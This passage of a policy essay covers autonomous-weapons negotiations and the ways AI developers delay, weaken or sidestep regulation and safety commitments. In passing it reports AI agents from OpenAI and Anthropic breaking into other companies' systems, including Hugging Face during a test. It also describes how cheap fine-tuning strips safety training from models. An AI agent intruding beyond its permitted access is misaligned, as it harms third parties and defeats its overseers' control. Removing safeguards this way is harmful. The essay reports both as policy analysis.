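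The experts have now agreed on one, which covers a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by the person operating it. The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this leaves important questions open. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would exclude a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that they operate together. In a network of sensors and weapons, the parts that find and strike a target may change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which parts belong to the weapon. States might have to carry out the legal reviews required for new weapons on equipment that is not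 a weapon.

The group's chair says the new wording means the same as the old. Even if Sari is right, negotiators could settle such questions while writing a treaty, so those questions are a poor reason not to start negotiating.

Another argument is that existing law is enough. Armies must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. An army that ignores these duties is unlikely to obey a new treaty, and states might take a list of banned systems to mean that all others are allowed. Russia sees no convincing case for further restrictions. It agrees that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

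That last condition is the main weakness of the argument, because existing law doesn't specify how much an operator must know about a target or how long a weapon may search for one unsupervised. If each state settles these questions for itself, the result could be what Austria called "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

The September cuts also make the argument less convincing. Brazil said the final text fell short of recognising a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, a ban Brazil considers existing law. If existing law already forbids such weapons, states should lose nothing by repeating the ban in a new text. The case for clarifying the law in a treaty is stronger if, as opponents could reply, states disagree about what it requires. The United States did ask for more time to work out how existing rules apply.

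Opponents also argue that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. A machine doesn't panic or seek revenge, and it can hold fire without fearing for its life. They say the fair comparison is with frightened soldiers and unguided shells, and that if machines kill fewer civilians than these do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

There is little evidence to settle the matter. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says that these systems struggle to understand context and that the risk of misidentifying a target is very high, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Mother Jones (2026) cites a UN report that attributes more than 80% of 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026 to drone strikes, including some by semi-autonomous drones. That figure does not separate semi-autonomous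 drones from piloted ones, and nobody knows how many people other weapons would have hurt instead. Autonomy could also make attacks cheaper and so more frequent, which could leave civilians worse off even if each attack were more accurate.

If autonomous weapons do reduce casualties, as promised, that is a good argument against banning all of them. But most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit only some systems and regulate the rest. An army that trusts its weapons' accuracy should have little difficulty accepting a duty to make them reliable and predictable, although it may not want to reveal its test results to rivals.

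### The review conference of November 2026

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November to decide whether to start negotiations. Guterres appealed by video for a binding agreement. Russia then refused to accept the agenda unless observers, including the EU and civil-society groups, waited until the end of the conference to speak. The established rules allow observers to comment on each item. A Russian delegate accused the EU of lying and making "politically motivated" statements at earlier meetings, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Schranken für autonome Waffen*. No other state supported the Russian demand.

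A majority vote would have ended the matter, but the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, halted proceedings before noon, and six hours later he was still looking for a solution. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that Russia's representative promised the conference "full, positive and constructive support". Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

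Whatever its motive, Russia used up scarce time. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the dispute led to several formal meetings being cancelled. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted that procedural disagreements had also kept the parties from reviewing how well states apply the convention. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus, and Russia's conduct on the first day fits that description.

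The United States took a more conciliatory approach and proposed a five-year process to write non-binding guidelines. This would have put off the question of binding rules until the 2030s. It may still have been more than a delaying tactic, because guidelines that the American armed forces follow could do more good than a treaty the United States refuses to join. The proposal's weakness was its five-year timeline, since the experts had already agreed on much of the content.

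The parties reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate", Thöni told AFP, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

| Mandate or proposal | Task | Time allowed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 mandate | Formulate elements of an instrument | Three years | Left open |
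| United States' proposal | Develop guidelines | Five years | Non-binding |
| ICRC's and campaigners' proposal | Draft rules | One year | Binding |
| November 2026 mandate | Elaborate an instrument | Two years | Left open; experts to make recommendations |

The new mandate goes further than the one from 2023. The experts previously had only to list the elements of an instrument, but now they must produce one and address whether it should be binding. The United States also accepted a much shorter timetable than it wanted. The choice of verb may matter little in practice, since states will bargain over the wording either way. Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, while the coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

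Both descriptions are fair. Opponents gave up time but kept their veto, so they can still block the instrument itself, a recommendation to make it binding, or a new protocol in 2028.

### How many states want binding rules

In October 2026, a month before the conference, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

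According to the ICRC's statement, this vote took place in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, though several news reports described it as the Assembly adopting the resolution. Every member state has a seat on the committee, so the result is a good guide to their opinions. But the committee only recommends texts. The full Assembly normally takes the final vote in December, and even if it passes, the resolution would not oblige anyone to negotiate.

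The number of supporters depends on what they are asked to support:

| What states supported | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations on autonomous weapons | 163 | The Straits Times |
| Swift adoption of a binding treaty | Nearly 100 | The News International |
| Negotiations based on the experts' draft | More than 70, of which 66 are CCW parties | Stop Killer Robots |
| A strict timetable for negotiating binding rules | At least 50 | IBTimes UK |
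| A formal proposal to launch negotiations on a binding agreement | 7 | NetNewsLedger |

These counts are only roughly comparable because they come from different dates and cover different groups of states. The figure in Stop Killer Robots (2026) dates from August, before the experts had finished their text, and more states may have become willing to negotiate since. The figure of seven, from NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), includes only the countries that made the proposal, among them Brazil, Austria and New Zealand. It gives little indication of how many others would have supported it. Still, a campaigner who cites 163 states is counting many that have not asked for binding rules.

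China's abstention fits what Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls its "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In September it supported developing new rules within the CCW and asked only that the mandate be "mutually acceptable". As long as Russia and the United States are willing to block a treaty, China can avoid the treaty's limits without being blamed for blocking it.

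### Falling support for the REAIM texts

No government can veto the texts of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), because each decides whether to endorse them. The texts are also non-binding, so endorsing one should be easy. More than 50 states endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024. When the third summit closed in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending had endorsed its text. The host's later list has 45, still fewer than in 2023.

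Some delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made governments hesitant to sign joint statements. The timing fits, since the United States had endorsed the first two texts but not the third. The lack of a US endorsement could also have discouraged governments that were waiting for the United States to go first. But neither explanation accounts for China, which endorsed the 2023 text but had already declined to endorse the Seoul text.

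The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear that they will restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. This fear already existed when support was growing, so it can explain the fall only if it has become stronger. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research suggested that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. If so, endorsements fell partly because the text was more demanding, and support for the general idea has declined less than the number of endorsements. The ten later endorsements suggest that some governments may have needed more time.

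### Norms that armies set by using weapons

While diplomats negotiate, armies are deciding in practice how much human control is enough. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that developing, testing and using a weapon can also create norms, and they criticise the usual picture, in which states first agree on a norm and then follow it. Operators and engineers settle on procedures that work, and other forces adopt them. Procedures chosen for their efficiency can then come to seem appropriate without any public debate.

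Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones. This helps a drone reach its target after jamming cuts the link to its pilot. If most armies adopt this method, "human control" may come to mean that a person chose the target at the start, even if nobody can call off the attack. Negotiators would then find it hard to ask for a stricter definition, because it would make a common weapon illegal.

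States' existing practice can also shape the talks directly. In September the United States proposed that states voluntarily share information about how they apply the law to autonomous weapons, and said this would inform the new instrument. Other armies could copy any good safeguards this reveals. But the states with the most weapons will have the most practice to report, so what they already do could become the starting point for the rules.

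Bode and Huelss's argument has limits, because a common practice doesn't always become accepted, as Russia's extensive use of landmines shows. Secrecy also makes it harder for practice to set a norm, because outsiders often cannot tell how much a person was involved in an attack. Experts told the news agency dpa that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, while Human Rights Watch cites growing reports of their deployment. This disagreement may be partly about definitions. The experts' new definition covers what a weapon can do, so it could include a system that can attack on its own even if its owner always has a person approve the strike.

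Still, delay helps the opponents of new rules. Each year without a treaty, armies acquire more weapons that they would have to modify or give up under one, and more experience that they can cite as proof that existing safeguards are enough.

### A treaty without the holdouts

Supporters could leave the CCW and negotiate a treaty among willing states, as states did for landmines. They could do this through the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, or at a separate conference. A Stop Killer Robots representative had already called the CCW conference a dead end in 2021, according to Stern. A treaty written elsewhere could restore the provisions that the experts cut in September and ban weapons with unpredictable effects and weapons that target people directly, as the ICRC wants.

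Singapore gave the clearest argument against this in September. It shared the hope for binding rules but said that a premature treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. The objection is stronger here than it was for landmines, because giving up autonomous weapons does not protect a country from a neighbour's and may even put its soldiers in more danger.

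A treaty on autonomous weapons could still be useful without the major powers. It would commit its members before they built large arsenals, and could stop their companies from supplying parts to others. It could also make the weapons less acceptable, which might influence governments that have no pressing need for them. It would do less to keep them from armed groups and criminals. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, says that some autonomous weapons are already easy to buy or even make.

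Members of a treaty banning autonomous weapons could also reserve the right to use them if an enemy did so first. Many states joined the 1925 ban on using poison gas on a similar condition. This would make it easier for a country with a dangerous neighbour to join. But its army would have to keep autonomous weapons ready, so the treaty would restrain their use more than their spread.

Leaving the CCW now would probably split the supporters. South Africa opposes moving the talks, and Brazil still considers the CCW the best path, though not indefinitely. Many of the 163 states that voted for negotiations might not follow campaigners to another forum. It therefore makes sense to stay until 2028 while preparing an alternative. Preparing one could also help the talks within the CCW, because India and Russia want to keep the subject there and have more reason to compromise if others might move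 it. The threat to leave is believable only if supporters decide in advance what they will do if the 2028 text is non-binding, and which governments would host and pay for negotiations without the holdouts.

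## How AI developers weaken rules and commitments

AI developers have no vote at the UN and cannot block a text in Geneva, but the largest can spend heavily on politics. Some of their methods resemble those of governments, such as refusing a rule or offering a weaker substitute. Another method, publishing a model's weights, is specific to developers.

### Signing, refusing and signing in part

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to help developers meet the AI Act's binding duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. Independent experts wrote the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that make the most advanced models.

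Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, still including the best-known developers from the original group.

| Position in September 2026 | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others |
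| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others |

Meta said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI called the copyright provisions an overreach. The law still applies to both companies despite their refusals. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that opts out of a chapter loses an easy way to prove that it complies on that subject. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

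The code is therefore better protected against holdouts than a summit declaration. A refusal still does some damage, because regulators need more time to check a company that proves its compliance in its own way. But there are signs that the code and the law together affect what companies do. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its safety practices fit the EU code and California's law on frontier AI.

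### Delaying and overriding laws

Companies that dislike a law can ask for more time, which sounds more modest than asking for repeal. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years. That November the Commission proposed a delay in its Digital Omnibus package. The new dates took effect in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the date for high-risk systems such as those that sort job applicants moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for AI built into products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

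The companies had a reasonable argument, since the technical standards they needed for compliance were late. The EU might have had to wait for the standards anyway, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying achieved. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, regards the omnibus as deregulation. Two of its objections have little to do with the late standards. It says the wider package weakens the definition of personal data and gives developers more freedom to train AI on sensitive information.

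In the United States, Congress has passed no general AI law, so the states have written their own. The technology industry wants a single national standard that would override, or "preempt", these state laws. The table shows the main attempts to stop or override them, mostly as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and two companion articles.

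| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | Still in force in November 2026, without a statute behind it |
| February 2026 | A White House letter opposing a Utah bill | The bill died in the state senate |
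| May 2026 | A trade group's request that Connecticut's governor veto an AI law | He signed it |
| By May 2026 | Lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department over Colorado's AI Act | Colorado replaced the Act before any court ruled |
| July 2026 | A clause in the federal FRONTIER Act barring new state duties on developers in three areas | Its co-author is rewriting it to spare stronger state laws |

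The broad attempt in Congress was rejected almost unanimously, but pressure on individual states worked twice. Colorado's new law relies on notices to the public, and the privacy group EPIC said that it drops "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This change did not require a court ruling in xAI's favor. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, though, because Colorado's governor already had doubts about the original Act when he signed it in 2024.

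A Utah bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent but went no further after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, has since defeated a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

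There are serious arguments for preemption. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group that opposed the Connecticut law, said in a December debate that states define AI products differently and sometimes contradict each other, for example by demanding age checks while restricting the data needed for them. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Schruers thinks small companies suffer most. His group also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

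The most important feature of a federal law is whether it sets a ceiling or a floor for state laws. A ceiling bars states from requiring more than Congress does, whereas a floor overrides only weaker state laws. Industry opponents of strict rules may therefore prefer a weak federal law with a ceiling to no federal law at all, and can campaign for it as supporters of regulation. They have much less to gain from a floor, because the strictest states would keep their rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, may go ahead with a floor even without her Republican partner.

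### What election money bought

Two networks of political groups focused on AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future favours light federal regulation, and its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First favours stricter rules. Its main group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

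| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is poor evidence of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats, some with little record on AI. It also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

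The network's most prominent success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress. It spent $8 million against him in the June Democratic primary. But Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone cannot explain why he lost. The network's campaign may have mattered more as a warning to state legislators that writing an AI bill could bring their opponents help on that scale.

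The victory over Bores also brought a backlash. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. The network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. A group with close links to Leading the Future did support a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the group's spending on that senator at $4.8 million, and NDTV Profit gives a somewhat lower figure.

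Democrats won both houses of Congress, many of them after campaigning against the technology industry, but that doesn't guarantee new AI laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56, and the president can veto whatever passes. Because 41 senators can stop most bills, spending money on access to lawmakers can help opponents of regulation even when public opinion is hostile.

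### Complaints to trade negotiators

American technology companies can ask their own government to press other governments. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives cites a count of 260 complaints that ten American lobby groups made to US trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries. Restrictions on moving data across borders drew the most complaints, followed by taxes on digital services and rules for cloud computing. Canada, Brazil and the EU were among the most frequent targets.

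The method links a digital rule to something else the foreign government needs. A lobby group describes the rule as a trade barrier, American negotiators add it to their demands, and the other government must weigh the rule against tariffs on its cars or steel. No technology company could make that threat itself. In June 2025, Canada gave up its digital services tax two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

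That tax was not an AI rule, and most of the 260 complaints seem to be about other digital policies, so they are better evidence that the method is strong than that it has affected AI norms so far. The number of complaints also measures effort rather than results, since negotiators can ignore them. Some of the complaints deserve consideration, because a law that forces companies to keep data inside a country may protect privacy in one place but make it easier for the police to seize the data in another.

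### Pledges in place of law

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The signatories promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent board members oversee it all. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

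According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own inspector, who reports to the company's board. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could make the audits more comparable.

Meta refused to sign the EU code, which is backed by law, but signed the accord, which is not. Microsoft signed the EU code. Its chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. Meta's choices are consistent with a preference for promises it can break with little consequence, though two decisions are weak evidence of one. Microsoft's decision not to sign the accord suggests that signing had as much to do with politics as with safety.

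The best evidence on whether companies keep such promises comes from an earlier set, the eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score each company on public evidence that it had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

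A zero in that study means a company published nothing to show it had kept the promise. The company may have good security that it does not describe, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. But outsiders cannot tell whether it does, and companies are under little pressure to keep a promise when nobody can check.

Pledges can also spread a practice. The number of companies that publish a safety framework for frontier models more than doubled in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report. The accord hasn't ended the demand for legislation either, since Trahan's plans to strengthen the FRONTIER Act came seven weeks later. The main risk is that the administration, which has already rejected mandatory licensing, can now cite the accord against any proposal to require the same audits by law.

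### Promises that depend on rivals

Most frontier developers have a written policy on how dangerous a model may be before it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI updated its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would do this only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, publicly admitted the adjustment, judged that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and still kept its safeguards at a more protective level.

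Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership decides whether to accept recommendations and a board committee oversees those decisions, so OpenAI itself would judge whether its conditions were met.

Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless developers adopt them widely. Anthropic went further in February 2026 by removing its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

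One developer's defection can spread to others through a clause like OpenAI's, even if everyone follows its conditions. In the earlier example, ten developers each have a 1% yearly chance of a serious accident. Suppose all but J have adopted such a clause.

1. J releases a dangerous model without the usual safeguards, which raises its own chance of an accident to 10%.
2. I, which competes with J, confirms that the risks have changed and announces an adjustment. Its weaker safeguards give it a 3% chance of an accident, so it is still much safer than J. The chance of at least one accident among the ten rises by less than two percentage points, and I decides that this is not a meaningful increase.
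3. H had ignored J, which sells to different customers. But I is a close rival and no longer has comparable safeguards, so H adjusts as well.
4. The other developers follow, each responding to the one before and each adding less than two points.

| Situation | Yearly chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|
| All ten keep full safeguards | 9.6% |
| J defects | 17.8% |
| I adjusts | 19.4% |
| Four developers have adjusted | 24.2% |
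| All nine have adjusted | 31.6% |

The nine adjustments together raise the risk by more than J's defection did, although every other developer has stayed safer than J and passed its own test. The test is weak because it doesn't require a developer to count the further adjustments that its own is likely to cause. If it did, developer I would probably have failed at the second step.

A promise like Anthropic's, to pause only if it has a significant lead, can fail without anyone breaking it. If two developers have made this promise and are level, neither has to pause. The promise is therefore weakest when the race is closest, which is when models of such races predict the most corner-cutting.

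Still, the alternative to a conditional promise may be an unconditional one that nobody believes. A company that states its conditions in advance is more honest than one that quietly drops a safeguard later. Arms control is conditional too, though the comparison would be closer if a developer also promised to restore its safeguards once its rival improved.

In 2026 OpenAI moved in the opposite direction from its clause. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company then paused some of its training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and its new requirements slow down releases. This is OpenAI's own account, and the company was responding to its own accident rather than to a competitor's. But it accepted the delay even though it faced competition at the time.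 In August Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the clause may change.

### Releasing the weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), which argues for openness, cites an experiment in which ten training examples costing less than $0.20 undid a model's safety training. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough.

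Companies usually release a model's weights to gain customers, outside improvements or prestige, and few do so to defeat regulation. Whatever the developer intended, a norm against dangerous uses is harder to enforce on an open model, and regulators cannot later undo the release.

Safeguards on a closed model are useful only until open models catch up. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind on average. On Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September 2026, and Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its own open model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. That gap doesn't convert directly into months, and a model can be further behind in one dangerous skill than in general ability. But if the delay is around three months, a rule that governs only closed models is useful for a very short time.

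Gomes argues that restricting open weights would make things worse. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that advanced AI needs. For most of the others, downloading a model is the only way to adapt advanced AI without depending on a foreign company. If rich countries block those downloads, he expects people to turn to informal channels and to suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody can monitor them. He adds that closed models have the same weakness, since the ten-example attack also worked on one that OpenAI let customers retrain.

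He is right that the attack is not unique to open models, but a company that hosts its own model can close the loophole the same day, while the publisher of an open model cannot fix copies that others have already downloaded. His evidence on smuggling is also indirect. One American investigation traced $160 million of chips that got around export controls, which restrict hardware. The case shows that determined buyers evade controls, but it gives little evidence of what they would do without open models.

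The democratic argument for openness is stronger than the safety argument. Independent researchers can examine an open model for bias or censorship without asking permission, and a government cannot cut off its citizens' access to a model they already have. Gomes wants to keep these benefits by building safeguards into the chips that run the models, which could then confirm that a model was running within agreed limits. He acknowledges that older chips would lack these safeguards. The safeguards could also let a government monitor its critics' computers.

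Small models are also hard to regulate. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Stripping the safeguards from a smaller model takes only a tiny fraction of that, so the most dangerous change to it may be too small for the rules to cover.

### Developers that ask for rules

Some developers have supported regulation. Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI law before it passed in 2025, and developers have also backed a binding law in Illinois. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of development across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI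 had already published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) after the Hugging Face attack. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

In 2026, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause and gave about $40 million to a group that wants stricter laws. These actions are consistent if the company fears falling behind more than it minds testing. A developer in that position has good reason to support laws that also bind its competitors and to avoid making promises alone.

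Critics suspect that AI companies are seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests, often by keeping out competitors. A company with billions in revenue can afford auditors and lawyers that a start-up can't. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies met White House officials in August 2026 about the government's unpublished rules for frontier models, and that smaller developers were unhappy. A company that knows the rules months before its competitors has an advantage even if the rules are fair.

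Developers can also write the first draft of the rules. In June 2026 OpenAI published *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law. Khan (2026) notes in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that it appeared the day after a White House executive order on AI, when the government was still looking for a federal approach. A developer that supplies a complete text at such a moment has a good chance of deciding which proposals others debate.

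But many of these laws are hard to explain as barriers to newcomers. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and Utah's bill reserved its heaviest duties for those with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. Such rules apply to Anthropic and OpenAI but not to most start-ups. The charge is more plausible for licensing, or for an agreement among the leading companies to slow down, which would also protect them from competition. Outside evaluators raise less suspicion because they limit only the company that invites them.

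A rule can be sound even if its supporters are self-interested. Companies that want no rules at all can also use the capture argument to present their opposition as a defence of small business.

### Chinese and American developers compared

American developers resist rules mostly in public, by suing states, funding candidates and refusing to sign codes of practice. An open campaign against a ministry would be dangerous for Chinese developers, who need the authorities' approval before they offer a chatbot to the public. They influence rules less visibly, while the rules are being drafted. The April 2023 draft of China's rules on generative AI required training data and output to be accurate, but the final version in July required only effective steps to improve accuracy and exempted systems that the public cannot use. Companies and academics had asked for changes, though officials' worries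 about economic growth may have mattered as much.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments through a government-linked industry alliance in December 2024. They publish much less than American developers do about how they keep these commitments. For the Future of Life Institute's two *AI Safety Index* reports of 2025, independent experts graded companies largely on public evidence. No company scored above a C+, and the Chinese developers ranked at or near the bottom. This may be partly because companies under mandatory state review see less need to explain themselves to outsiders, which the grades cannot take into account.

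Chinese and American companies differ more in what they release. The strongest open-weight models in September 2026 came from Chinese companies, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their best models closed. Beijing can control what a chatbot says about politics when a company runs it in China, but it has no more power than Washington over a copy on a server in São Paulo. If a Chinese developer published a highly capable model with weak protections, OpenAI could cite it as the rival system its clause describes and loosen its own safeguards. Neither company could then recall the model to restore OpenAI's earlier promise.

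## When liberal powers' security interests conflict with the norms they promote

OpenAI's clause would let the company loosen its safeguards if a rival were dangerous enough. Democratic governments keep a similar freedom for themselves when they think their security is at stake, and their opponents call this hypocrisy. The word covers three different situations:

- Breaking one's own norm. A government condemns spying on journalists and then spies on them.
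- Applying a norm only to adversaries. A government criticises a rival for conduct it tolerates in an ally.
- Having different interests from an ally. Two governments share a norm, but enforcing it costs one of them more. For example, when the Netherlands stops the Dutch company ASML from selling its best chipmaking machines to China, the lost sales are Dutch and not American.

Only the first two fit the term. A Dutch minister who asks for more time has not betrayed any norms, though an opponent has a strong incentive to claim otherwise.

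### Terrorism, trade and democracy promotion

After September 2001, two American aims conflicted. Carothers (2003), in *Promoting Democracy and Fighting Terror*, describes a temptation to put democratic scruples aside and seek closer ties with autocracies in the Middle East and Asia. He also describes a growing belief in Washington that the lack of democracy in many of these countries helped breed Islamic extremism.

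A government that criticizes a partner's abuses can lose military access that its allies keep. The United States used an air base in Uzbekistan for the war in Afghanistan and said relatively little about abuses in President Islam Karimov's prisons. In May 2005, Uzbek troops killed hundreds of people, most of them unarmed, in the city of Andijan. The United States called for an international inquiry, and Karimov soon ordered American forces to leave. Germany kept its own base in Uzbekistan for another decade, and the EU dropped the last of its sanctions in 2009.

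Trade policy gave the Bush administration another way to reward its friends. In *Punishing Democracy*, Carothers (2003) warned that the administration was in danger of losing a workable balance between security and democracy, citing its handling of free trade agreements. Singapore, where one party has governed since 1959, supported the invasion of Iraq and signed its agreement at the White House in May 2003. Chile, a democracy that had opposed the war on the UN Security Council, waited another month and signed in Miami. The punishment was mild, since Chile still got its agreement, but other elected governments could see that Washington valued support for the war more than democracy.

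The political scientists Sonja Grimm and Julia Leininger distinguish conflicts between democracy promotion and other aims, such as security, from conflicts within democracy promotion itself. For instance, an early election may give power to armed factions before there are courts to restrain them. A government facing either kind of conflict has to rank its aims, which it can do honestly, but it is being hypocritical if it denies having ranked them.

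Some evidence suggests that liberal powers are less likely to punish friendly states for abuses. Richard Nielsen studied aid to 118 developing countries between 1981 and 2004 and found that donors tended to cut aid over repression when the recipient had no close political ties to them, when the abuses hurt the donors themselves, or when the abuses were widely publicised. Christian von Soest and Michael Wahman studied American and EU sanctions on autocracies from 1990 to 2010 and found that coups were the most likely trigger. After lesser offences, such as a disputed election, poor countries and countries that did not align with the West were more likely to face sanctions. Political alignment may not explain all of this, because the same study found that the senders preferred vulnerable targets, where sanctions were more likely to work.

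### Exemptions in AI law

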